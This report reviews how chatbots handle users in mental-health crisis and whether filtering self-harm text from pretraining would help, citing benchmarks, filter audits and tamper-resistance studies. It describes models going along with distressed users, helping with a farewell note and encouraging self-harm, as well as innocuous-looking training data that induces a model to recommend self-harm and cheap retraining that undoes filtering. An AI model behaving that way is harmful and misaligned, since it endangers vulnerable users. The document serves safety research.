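| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer practical steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
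| Point out that it can't replace professional care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did best when they had to avoid doing something and worst when they had to take action. The bottom row matters less than it appears to, because the drafting model put a criterion about disclaimers in every checklist and the clinicians gave these criteria very little weight. The row above it is harder to dismiss, because a reply can be kind and harmless and still not give the user a next step.

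Chatbots' performance on referral is somewhere in between. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the resource steps the clinician had specified. A model could mention a crisis line and still fail because the clinician wanted a more specific service or a safety step.

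Rein and colleagues looked more closely at 200 of these conversations. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. If the sample is representative, a model that fully recognised a crisis gave no referral of any kind about 2% of the time. Its final reply contained no referral about 6% of the time, sometimes because it had given one earlier and did not repeat it.

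Those rates are much less alarming than 35%, though one failure in fifty conversations is still a lot for products with hundreds of millions of users. Models also differed widely. After recognising a crisis, the strongest model missed a resource step in 15.9% of conversations and the weakest in 69.6%. Rein and colleagues cite another team's study of ten general-purpose models, which used a test called VERA-MH. Those models were also strongest at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

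Models scored only slightly better when the danger was greater, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting. Of the 23 subjects in the test, self-injury without suicidal intent had the lowest average, 62.8%. Models also scored about six points lower in conversations of several messages than in single exchanges, although the longer conversations may simply have been harder.

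In a separate set of 20 much longer conversations, each about 40 exchanges, people trained to provoke failures tested one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They recorded at least one serious failure in 18 of the 20, most often that the model went along with the user when it should have stepped in. The testers were trying to cause failures, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter them, but agreement that builds over a long conversation is a danger for those users too.

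A high checklist score doesn't guarantee a good reply. Longer replies tended to score better. The leading model's replies were typically 747 words long, more than twice the median, and someone in acute distress may not read that much. Adjusting for length dropped the model from first place to seventh. Scores were only weakly related to whether clinicians said they would send the reply. A checklist also can't measure whether the person would use a hotline number. The people with the most serious conditions in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were the least keen on escalation, so a reply that gives the right hotline may score well without helping much.

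A safeguard can also fail independently of the model's judgement. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of its attempts, apparently because a filter had blocked the answer. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, and people using Claude's own app may never encounter it. Fable 5.1 returned empty replies in just 1.7% of attempts.

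### Could training data explain these failures?

A model may respond badly to someone in crisis because its pretraining text included too much about self-harm, because it included too little, or because of how its developer trained it to behave. Removing self-harm content from pretraining would be an obvious remedy in the first case and an obvious mistake in the second, but its effect in the third is less clear.

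Method leakage is the failure that excess knowledge could explain, but knowledge alone doesn't produce an answer. GPT-5 could presumably have answered many of the very-high-risk questions but never did. GPT-5.1 directly answered more than twice the share of high-risk questions that GPT-5 did, and a change in how readily the model answers explains this more easily than a sudden gain in knowledge. Some high-risk questions can also be answered with facts from public-health research, which a filter aimed at instructions would leave in the training data.

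The clearest possible case of missing knowledge is a small one, an outdated hotline number. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes the 2025 study for which McBain and colleagues wrote their 30 questions. When ChatGPT declined to answer one, it consistently gave users an old hotline number instead of 988. The web contains many years of prevention pages with the old number, so a model trained on them could easily learn the wrong one. A filter that removed prevention text might keep it from learning either number. But a developer can fix this without changing pretraining, by putting the current number in the system prompt or a banner.

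Missed hints of distress are a more serious candidate for a problem that filtering could worsen, as its opponents expect. In one of Ash's three failures, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH", which can stand for self-harm, in the user's last message. Llama 4 Maverick, which scored lowest in DistressBench, met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising distress. However, its replies were also the shortest in the test, and the clinicians' criteria didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could just respond to it. Some of Maverick's low score may therefore reflect short replies rather than missed distress.

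Rein and colleagues tried to separate what models can't do from what they can do but don't. They paired a model's reply that had failed a criterion with a clinician's reply that met it. They asked the same model which was the better message to send, without saying which was its own. Then they showed it the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. They left Maverick out of the results because it was poor at telling even a deliberately weak reply from a good one, so a lack of ability may still explain its failures.

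For the other 21 models, only 4.1% of the lost marks (3.5% for recognising distress) came from criteria that the model couldn't apply even when given them. Another 11% or so came from cases where the model preferred the clinician's reply to its own. The remaining 85% came from cases where the model could identify which reply met the criterion but did not prefer it.

This is good evidence that the models' main problem is not a lack of knowledge, with two qualifications. First, picking out a good reply is easier than writing one. When the researchers gave models their own account of what had been missing and asked for a new reply, it met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. Second, some models may have rejected the clinicians' replies more because of their style than their content, since they more often preferred a better reply when another model had written it.

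A larger problem is that these tests can't show how filtering would affect a model's responses. The general-purpose models tested had probably all been trained on a great deal of text about suicide and self-harm, since their training data came from the web. They seldom fail through ignorance, which could be because the knowledge is easy to acquire even without such text, or equally because they learned it from that text. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing a model trained without such text.

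Most of the other failures look like trained behaviour, such as Ash refusing to discuss statistics or a model trained to be useful helping with a farewell note. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team also concludes that alignment and safety engineering matter more to the quality of crisis replies than a model's size or whether its weights are open. The team compared finished models, so it could not rule out an effect from differences in their pretraining data.

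Chatbots can also recognise distress without making a full referral. In most of these cases, the models had already mentioned some form of human help. When Rein and colleagues asked them to compare replies, the models defended the omission in 39.4% of their explanations about missing resources. Some of these omissions may have been right, since clinicians also disagree about when to escalate. Removing self-harm text from pretraining would not make these referrals more complete, and keeping it has not been enough to do so.

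## Can a filter tell harmful self-harm text from recovery and clinical text?

Published evidence suggests that filters can make this distinction only roughly. They can find text about suicide and self-harm fairly well, but they often confuse pages that encourage self-harm with pages that help people stop. They are least reliable on personal accounts of distress or recovery.

### How filters work

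The simplest filter drops every page from a list of websites without checking the text. This works for a site that exists to promote self-harm, as long as someone has added it to the list, but not for a large forum that mixes harmful posts with supportive ones.

A word list matches words regardless of context. Google used the best-known list, which consists mainly of sexual terms, to clean C4, a widely used training dataset.

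A classifier learns from labelled examples to score each page, and the developer chooses a cut-off above which pages are flagged. A lower cut-off raises recall, the share of harmful pages that the filter catches. It usually also lowers precision, the share of flagged pages that are harmful.

The most flexible option is a language-model judge, which reads each page and applies written instructions such as "keep advice on helping someone, even if it mentions a method". But running a large model on every page costs too much. Reflection, for example, started with 245 billion web pages for its open-weight model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Developers can instead have a judge label a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate it, as Reflection did to rate the quality of pages.

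Quality filters remove pages that look badly written or uninformative, whatever their subject. They probably have more effect than safety filters on how much self-harm text a model sees, because they remove much more text overall. After deleting duplicates, Reflection had about 47 trillion tokens of general English web text. Simple rules about features such as length, followed by a quality classifier, left 6.7 trillion, or 14%. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, word lists and toxicity classifiers removed at most 4.2% of the mentions of any group of people in a sample of web text, while quality filters removed between 11% and 45%.

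Quality filters may be especially likely to remove personal posts, though the evidence is limited. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), suicidal posts were generally shorter than the others, so a minimum-length rule could remove more of them. But a filter often evaluates a whole thread rather than a single post, so the length of each post may matter less.

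A classifier can also rate good writing as bad because its subject is uncomfortable. Reflection tested its classifier on a small set of deliberately tricky pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. It scored 0.91, while two widely used classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A quality filter is a poor substitute for a safety filter, because harmful text can be fluent and well organised. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to favour text resembling Wikipedia. It removed 15% of all sentences, but less than 10% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

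### What developers say they do

Developers disclose little about how they filter harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey found no mention of a harm-filtering strategy in the technical reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. In its Gemini report, Google said only that it removed harmful content according to its policies. Meta described detecting toxic text for Llama 3 and using that information later in development, without removing the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers published more about their filters for a while after 2021, then lost interest and came to rely on post-training instead.

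The 2026 reports suggest filtering is still crude. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) says most pretraining uses simple filters, such as lists of web addresses or swear words, that remove only a small amount of harmful text. Reflection filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" material and removed sensitive personal information, but says "tailored" detection of individual harms will come in future models.

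None of the seven filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested was designed to detect self-harm content. One word list mostly caught pornography, and the other caught racist and misogynist language. The classifiers targeted toxic language in general and often disagreed. Only 36% of the sentences that one classifier flagged were also flagged by another. If these filters are typical, much of the self-harm text that developers now remove is probably filtered out for unrelated reasons, such as swearing or a low quality score.

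### An audit of three million web pages

The most relevant audit is *Towards Safer Pretraining*, by a team at Microsoft. The team took a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned-up datasets made from it. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every page as safe, "topical" or "toxic" in five areas of harm.

One area, "self-inflicted harm", covers suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. The team classes recovery programmes and clinical guidelines as topical and wants to keep them. The toxic class, called "harmful" here, includes pages that romanticise suicide, communities that promote anorexia, and instructions for substance abuse.

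| Dataset | Harmful pages on self-inflicted harm | Topical pages on self-inflicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Cleaning the data did not reliably remove the harmful pages. C4 has a smaller share of them than the raw archive, but FineWeb has a larger one. FineWeb's quality filters removed many shopping sites and other poor pages, which raises the share of whatever is left. This effect also helps explain why both cleaned datasets have a larger share of topical pages than the raw archive does.

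The harmful label may include pages written by people who need help. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) together made up 91% of the harmful pages in this area, but the paper doesn't give separate figures for the two. Its definitions also don't specify how to classify a person's own account of wanting to die, so the judge may have labeled some of these accounts harmful. If most of the 91% is dieting pages, this problem is smaller, but the figures are also less informative about suicide.

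The classes also depend largely on a writer's intent, which can differ from a text's effect. Under the Microsoft scheme, a neutral news report is topical, so a filter that followed the scheme would aim to keep ordinary news reports of celebrity suicides, including ones that named the method. In the review by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, the strongest evidence of harm to readers concerns such reports.

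### What the error rates would mean in practice

Two experts labelled 491 pages to test the judge. On self-inflicted harm, its precision was 0.59, the lowest of the five areas, and its recall was 0.83.

Suppose a developer runs this judge over a million FineWeb pages and deletes those it labels as harmful in this area. The judge flags 1.6% of them, or 16,000 pages. At a precision of 0.59, about 9,440 of these are harmful and 6,560 are not. If those 9,440 are 83% of all the harmful pages, the total is about 11,370 (9,440 ÷ 0.83), and about 1,930 harmful pages stay in the training data.

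The 6,560 mistakes matter most for users in crisis if they are pages about recovery or care. The judge labelled another 13,000 pages as topical, so at worst, if every mistake were also topical, the filter would delete about a third of the topical text. The paper doesn't report how many of the mistakes were topical.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the test set held just 12 harmful and 38 topical pages in this area. The recall of 0.83 means the judge flagged 10 of the 12 harmful pages, and the precision of 0.59 means 7 of the 17 pages it flagged were false positives. The 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 0.36 to 0.78, which in the example would mean 5,800 to 12,500 correctly flagged pages.

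Precision also falls when harmful pages are rarer, as it does for detectors that look for users in crisis. About one page in 40 in the test set was harmful in this area, and the share on the open web is probably lower. Precision could fall most in C4, where the judge flagged only one page in 250. But the test set was harder than ordinary web text in one respect, because it had three topical pages for every harmful one. In FineWeb, the judge found slightly more harmful pages than topical ones. If the judge mainly confuses those two classes, its precision in FineWeb could be higher than 0.59.

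*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rechecked 975 pages from the open web that a safety classifier had put in its most severe class. It confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign, including source code and safety data sheets. The classifier covered all kinds of harm, so these figures don't apply directly to self-harm, but they show why a developer should check a sample of what a filter removes before trusting it.

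The Microsoft team also trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, to do the judge's work with less compute. The team measured its precision and recall on self-inflicted harm against the judge's labels, not the experts', and both were 0.88. These scores are much higher than the judge's own precision, but they show how well HarmFormer reproduces the judge's labels, presumably including many of the judge's mistakes.

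A newer judge might make fewer mistakes, but a developer would need to test it and adjust the instructions to suit it. The team had tuned its instructions for GPT-4o, which caught 79% of the harmful pages across all five areas. Given the same instructions, Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B caught only 23%.

### Sorting posts about suicide

Suicide researchers have worked on a similar problem because they want to measure how different kinds of posts affect readers. In *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022) labelled 3,202 tweets and used them to train several classifiers. The table compares one that relied on word frequencies with BERT, an early Google language model that takes context into account.

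| Kind of tweet | Word frequencies: precision / recall | BERT: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention message | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.89 |
| Report of a suicide | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| Personal story of coping or recovery | 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Personal story of suicidal thoughts or an attempt, with no sign of coping | 0.32 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.45 |

Prevention messages were the easiest to find because they use a few stock words, such as "hotline" and "prevention". A simple word filter could remove these messages, but the same words could also help a developer mark them as safe.

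Personal stories were harder to classify. BERT was much better at recognising recovery than a classifier based on word frequencies, but it still missed more than half of the stories of suicidal thoughts. Some of its other errors were jokes, exaggerations and song lyrics that it classified as serious.

People also disagree about how to label these stories. In a further sample, BERT labelled 17 of 110 coping stories as suicidal, and a second human coder agreed with BERT on six of those 17. On relevant tweets, BERT agreed with each coder almost as well as the two coders agreed with each other. A better classifier could correct BERT's clear mistakes, but it couldn't resolve cases where experts disagree on the label.

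Later work has had mixed results. In *A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content*, Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to 2,519 television and radio transcripts. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.90 for spotting celebrity suicides to 0.58 for choosing a transcript's main focus from 14 options. Performance depended much more on the number of training examples than on how difficult the researchers had expected a task to be. Developers could therefore improve these filters considerably by paying experts to label more text, although reading it is distressing.

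Larger models still have difficulty making this distinction. In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, Park, Baik and colleagues (2026) tested models on 452 posts that medical professionals had graded by their danger to readers. GPT-4 reached F1 scores of 0.66 for illegal posts and 0.77 for harmful ones. It did better when the researchers gave it a few labelled examples. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, a small OpenAI model without such examples had difficulty separating suicidal language from signs of other problems, such as depression.

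News articles may be easier to judge. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* found that ChatGPT-4 and human raters gave similar ratings of how well articles followed the World Health Organization's advice. Claude gave lower ratings on some scales. All these tests used models now well behind the best available, so their scores probably understate what a developer could achieve today.

### A recovery story that mentions an attempt

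An invented post might read, "I tried to end my life in my first year of college. I'm thirty now, and I'm glad I'm still here." It is a recovery narrative that describes a suicide attempt.

A post that describes a past suicide attempt and a sense of recovery can get different labels depending on the coders' rules. The Reddit benchmark divides 37,821 posts into suicidal and non-suicidal, and this post would count as suicidal because the definition includes any "discussion of past attempts". Under Metzler and colleagues' rules, the sense of recovery makes it a coping story. A filter trained on the Reddit labels to remove suicidal posts would therefore learn to delete recovery stories, and it could still score very well on a test that uses the same labels.

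BERT labelled a real tweet about recovery as suicidal, even though its training labels treated such stories as coping. The author described a difficult childhood and a long suicidal crisis, followed by a university degree and a full-time job. People shared the tweet about 2,200 times.

One solution is to give each text several labels instead of a single class. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) uses yes-or-no labels, including ones for earlier self-harm or suicidal behaviour, coping and access to means. Its instructions are to record hope even when the distress is severe. With labels like these, a developer could remove only the pages that give method information or encourage self-harm, and keep the others however much distress they contain.

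Pages that mix harmful and helpful text, such as a recovery story that describes the self-harm method in detail, would still be difficult to filter. A developer could remove only the dangerous words, using an approach like the one in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but would first need a filter that could find them.

### Coded words and lost voices

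People who write about self-harm often avoid the obvious words, some to get past moderators and others because their community talks that way. "Unalive", for instance, has become common slang for suicide. Word lists miss such terms until someone adds them, and a classifier may not recognise slang that is newer than its training examples.

A filter that searched for plain terms would remove pages by clinicians and charities but miss posts from a closed community that promoted self-harm in its own slang. Harmful text could then make up a larger share of the remaining self-harm content than it did before filtering. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in pretraining data.

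Tests on chat messages provide some indirect evidence. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) created 900 fictional crisis messages, 8.6% of which used slang or masked language. OpenAI's general moderation model flagged only 42% of the 900, but these messages also covered subjects such as neglect and psychosis, which moderation tools may not be designed to detect. On a second set of messages, about suicide and self-harm, the same model caught 88% of the crises. The overall scores don't show how many of the misses were due to slang. Nelson and most of the other researchers work for Verily, which developed a competing filter.

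Other languages make the problem harder. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate their Korean posts into English, it mistranslated some of the slang and abbreviations. The Microsoft audit covered only English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering can be effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists the web's many languages and cultural bias in moderation among the difficulties. A developer who filtered English carefully and other languages crudely could produce a model that understands distress better in English.

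In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the harm filters tended to remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The sexual word list, for instance, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the gap came from mentions of pornographic actors, which some developers would want to remove.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found a similar pattern for transgender people. Among sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged, the sexual word list had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. Because the sample included only flagged sentences, these figures don't show how often ordinary writing about either group gets removed.

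The researchers also asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on typical text may be lower. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information. In 16 cases, they wanted to keep first-person testimony.

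None of these filters was designed to detect self-harm, but they could still remove writing about it. A filter could remove a transgender teenager's account of how they stopped hurting themselves because it contains a word about sex or gender.

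## Would filtering stop a model from giving out methods?

Filtering can keep a model from learning a specialised subject, and retraining doesn't undo this as easily as it undoes the effects of post-training. Filtering would probably work less well for information about suicide and self-harm methods, because much of it is short, appears in many places and can be inferred from ordinary medical knowledge. Filtering also can't stop a chatbot from finding such information on the web, and it may do little to make a model less willing to share it.

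### An experiment with biology

The best case for filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text for some of them.

The filter starts with a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of the subject. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms and sends the rest to a classifier. About nine in ten documents never reach the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The strictest version had no classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

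They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and in the harder form of the test, where a model can't compare the options, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

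Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed. The filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Retraining on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons also quickly weakened those post-training safeguards, but it did not make the filtered models any better at the biology questions.

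Anthropic tested filtering on its own models in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering reduced the model's advantage over random guessing by 33%, and it preserved the model's useful abilities. That reduction is worthwhile, but about two-thirds of the advantage remained.

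### How hard the ignorance is to undo

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Text about self-harm would presumably be easier to get, because writing it doesn't require scientific expertise.

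Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resisted tampering. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the missing information may not fully explain it, because they could make the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models disappear or reverse without changing what either model could do at the start.

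Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a filtered model's ignorance last longer. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. First they filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They call this suppression.

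The table shows the results for their largest models. The middle columns give the rise in loss compared with a model trained on unfiltered text. Loss is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability, so a larger rise means a worse model. The last column shows how much medical text it took to retrain the filtered model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

| Treatment | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
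|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then "unlearning" after pretraining | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

Unlearning reduced the model's apparent knowledge the most, but the effect was almost as easy to undo as that of filtering alone. Undoing filtering alone took about 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of one novel. Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much, 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

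This seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their models withstood 300 million tokens of further training. The results differ partly because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers in general, which can improve as the model learns their vocabulary and style. Medicine is also a much broader subject than weapons-related biology, so plenty of it probably got through the filter. If breadth is the reason, filtering may also work poorly for self-harm, which people write about in medicine, news, fiction and everyday conversation.

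### Open-weight and hosted models

People who run an open-weight model themselves get none of the safeguards around the developer's own chatbot, and the developer can't fix or recall their copies. But any knowledge that filtering kept out of the model is also missing from those copies. O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that even a model that never refuses is unlikely to help much with something it knows nothing about.

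The retraining tests are designed around an attacker with a plan, some money and technical skill, which makes sense for biological weapons. Someone in a suicidal crisis is very unlikely to retrain a model first, so the $100 estimate matters less here than for weapons.

A more likely danger is that another company retrains an open-weight model for an app, perhaps a companion meant to be warm and agreeable. The company may weaken the model's refusals without meaning to, and its users may not know which model they are talking to. The Wikipedia result is the most relevant one for these users because it suggests that knowledge the model lacks would stay missing after harmless retraining, as long as the new text didn't supply it.

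Filtering is less useful for hosted chatbots, which refused nearly all of the most blatant requests in Stamatis and colleagues' tests, even though they were probably trained on a great deal of text about suicide. O'Brien and colleagues see filtering as a useful backup, since no classifier is likely to catch every attack. It could help in the remaining cases, such as long conversations in which the effects of safety training wear off, provided that it kept the model from learning the methods.

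### Why self-harm may be harder to filter than biology

Nobody has published a test of whether filtering would stop a model from giving out suicide methods, so this is an argument rather than a finding. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Information about suicide methods often doesn't fit that description. A single sentence can describe a method, and similar sentences appear in news reports, novels, court records and medical articles. A filter would have to catch nearly all of them to keep a model from learning the method.

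Filtering can come close to stopping a model from giving out methods, but it also removes other text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that found 98% of its target text. Only 44% of what it flagged was target text, however, and it removed more than 8% of the training data. With self-harm, the text removed by mistake could include much of the recovery and clinical text. According to the same paper, filtering fails when developers find only half of the harmful documents.

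A model may also work out what the filter removed. Ordinary medical writing explains what harms the body, and a capable model that has learned this may be able to answer a question about self-harm without having seen a text on the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts a similar case, in which researchers noticed that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data.

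The work on proteins gives some experimental support for this. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of increasing size on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a viral protein. As model size increased, the models trained without viral proteins improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered models (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), presumably because they had learned something from other proteins that also applied to viruses. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, so the experiment doesn't suggest that larger models overcome filtering.

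A study of image generators supports the same conclusion. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same model on collections of about eight million pictures with different shares of unsafe ones, such as those showing violence, nudity or self-harm. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 90% of which were attempts to get an unsafe picture.

| Training pictures | Share of generated pictures judged unsafe |
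|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe | 20.6% |
| No picture that the main safety classifier called unsafe | 16.6% |
| No picture that any of four safety classifiers called unsafe | 13.6% |

Filtering clearly reduced unsafe output, with no measurable loss of picture quality. But even with the strictest filter, the model produced about half as much unsafe output as it did after the most contaminated training. Friedrich and colleagues think the model can combine harmless elements from its training pictures into a harmful picture. For self-harm, they found no significant link between the share of unsafe pictures in training and the share in the output, but they compared only seven training sets.

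This comparison is limited because an unsafe picture is not an instruction, and because nearly all of the effect came from prompts for unsafe pictures. The researchers also hadn't filtered the data used earlier to train the part of the model that processes prompts. When they replaced that part with a version made to be safer, unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, so some of the unsafe output that remained after filtering came from the original version.

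If a model can infer methods from medical knowledge, a developer who wanted it not to know them would have to remove a lot of medicine too. That would do users in crisis more harm than good. A person who has already hurt themselves may need to know whether to call an ambulance, and a worried parent may want to know how to make a home safer. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment also shows that removing material on one subject can weaken a model in others, since their models got worse at biology as well as medicine.

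The argument is weaker for little-known methods. Detailed instructions for these may appear in only a few places on the web, like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, so filtering might work well on them. They may also be the most important instructions to keep from people at risk, because suicide-prevention guidance advises particular caution about novel methods. The information left after filtering would mostly be what many adults have already come across.

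But partial ignorance has its own danger, because a model that is willing to answer but doesn't know how may make something up. Made-up instructions for a biological weapon probably won't produce one that works, but a person who follows made-up instructions for self-harm may still be badly injured. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no training as assistants and mostly answered multiple-choice questions, so the results give little idea of what an ignorant chatbot would say to a person who kept asking.

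### When the information comes from somewhere else

A model can repeat information from its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write another 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model.

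A filtered chatbot that searches the web could still open a page that describes methods. Only its training to refuse and the company's other safeguards would then stop it from repeating them. A user can also paste in text from elsewhere and ask the chatbot to explain it.

Circuit breaking, one of the post-training safeguards in the study, helped with this. It disrupts a model's internal processing when dangerous material comes up. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer the biology questions even when given the abstract. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined supplied text with retraining, but users of a hosted chatbot can't retrain it.

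Circuit breaking is less clearly suited to self-harm. A model that stops working properly when dangerous biology comes up inconveniences a few biologists, but if it did so whenever suicide came up, someone who might be in danger would get nonsense or no reply. Developers would have to aim circuit breaking very narrowly at instructions for self-harm, so they would again have to tell those instructions apart from everything else people write about suicide.

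O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter a hosted model and then give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. For self-harm, a clinician's version of a chatbot might be able to look up detailed references that the public version couldn't. However, a company can control this access only on its own service, and many people in crisis use the public version.

### Knowledge and inclination

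A model gives out a method only if it has the information and tends to share it. Filtering out instructions targets the information, but some of the worst replies require no information about methods. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026), a catalogue of unexpected behaviour in leading open-weight models, includes encouraging self-harm among the dangerous behaviours.

A developer could try to prevent this by filtering out promotional text as well, but the evidence for that is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, one of them *Safety Pretraining*, in which researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to retrain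 for harmful purposes.

The researchers suggest that filtering worked for biology because a model has to learn precise facts from documents that contain them, and a filter can remove those few documents. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't require precise facts, so a model can pick up the habit from all sorts of text. They present this as speculation, and the studies also differed in their models, filters and tests, but it fits the results so far. If it's right, filtering out instructions for self-harm has a reasonable chance of reducing what a model knows about methods, while filtering out text that glorifies self-harm may not do much to stop a model from talking that way.

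More recent work from Transluce shows that training on text about other subjects can make a model more inclined to recommend self-harm. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm. More than 500 of the sets raised a small model's score for that behaviour, although they were not about self-harm and so contained nothing that a filter for such content is meant to remove.

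The effect was usually small. Ye and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 according to how clearly they recommended self-harm. After training on one especially natural-looking set, the model averaged 0.044 over 80 test messages, and only five of its replies showed any sign of the behaviour. Of the sets considered for this behaviour, 45% didn't raise the score above the model's normal range. The researchers were also deliberately looking for harmful side effects, using a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how often such effects happen by accident.

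Still, five bad replies out of 80 would be alarming in a real product, especially as most of the messages came from invented users who were distressed but hadn't mentioned self-harm. The effects were also hard for people to predict. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and guessed which of the eight behaviours a set would cause, they were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most sets caused several behaviours. A company that retrains an open-weight model on its own harmless data would therefore be wise to test how the model responds to distress afterwards, even if the original developer filtered the pretraining text.

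### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

Someone who wants information about methods can look for it on the web without a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues write that, in biology, a model that can find dangerous information with a search tool probably adds little, because a person could use the same tool directly. The argument seems even stronger for self-harm, since web pages about methods are easier to understand than scientific papers. On this view, filtering makes hardly any difference to what a determined person can find out.

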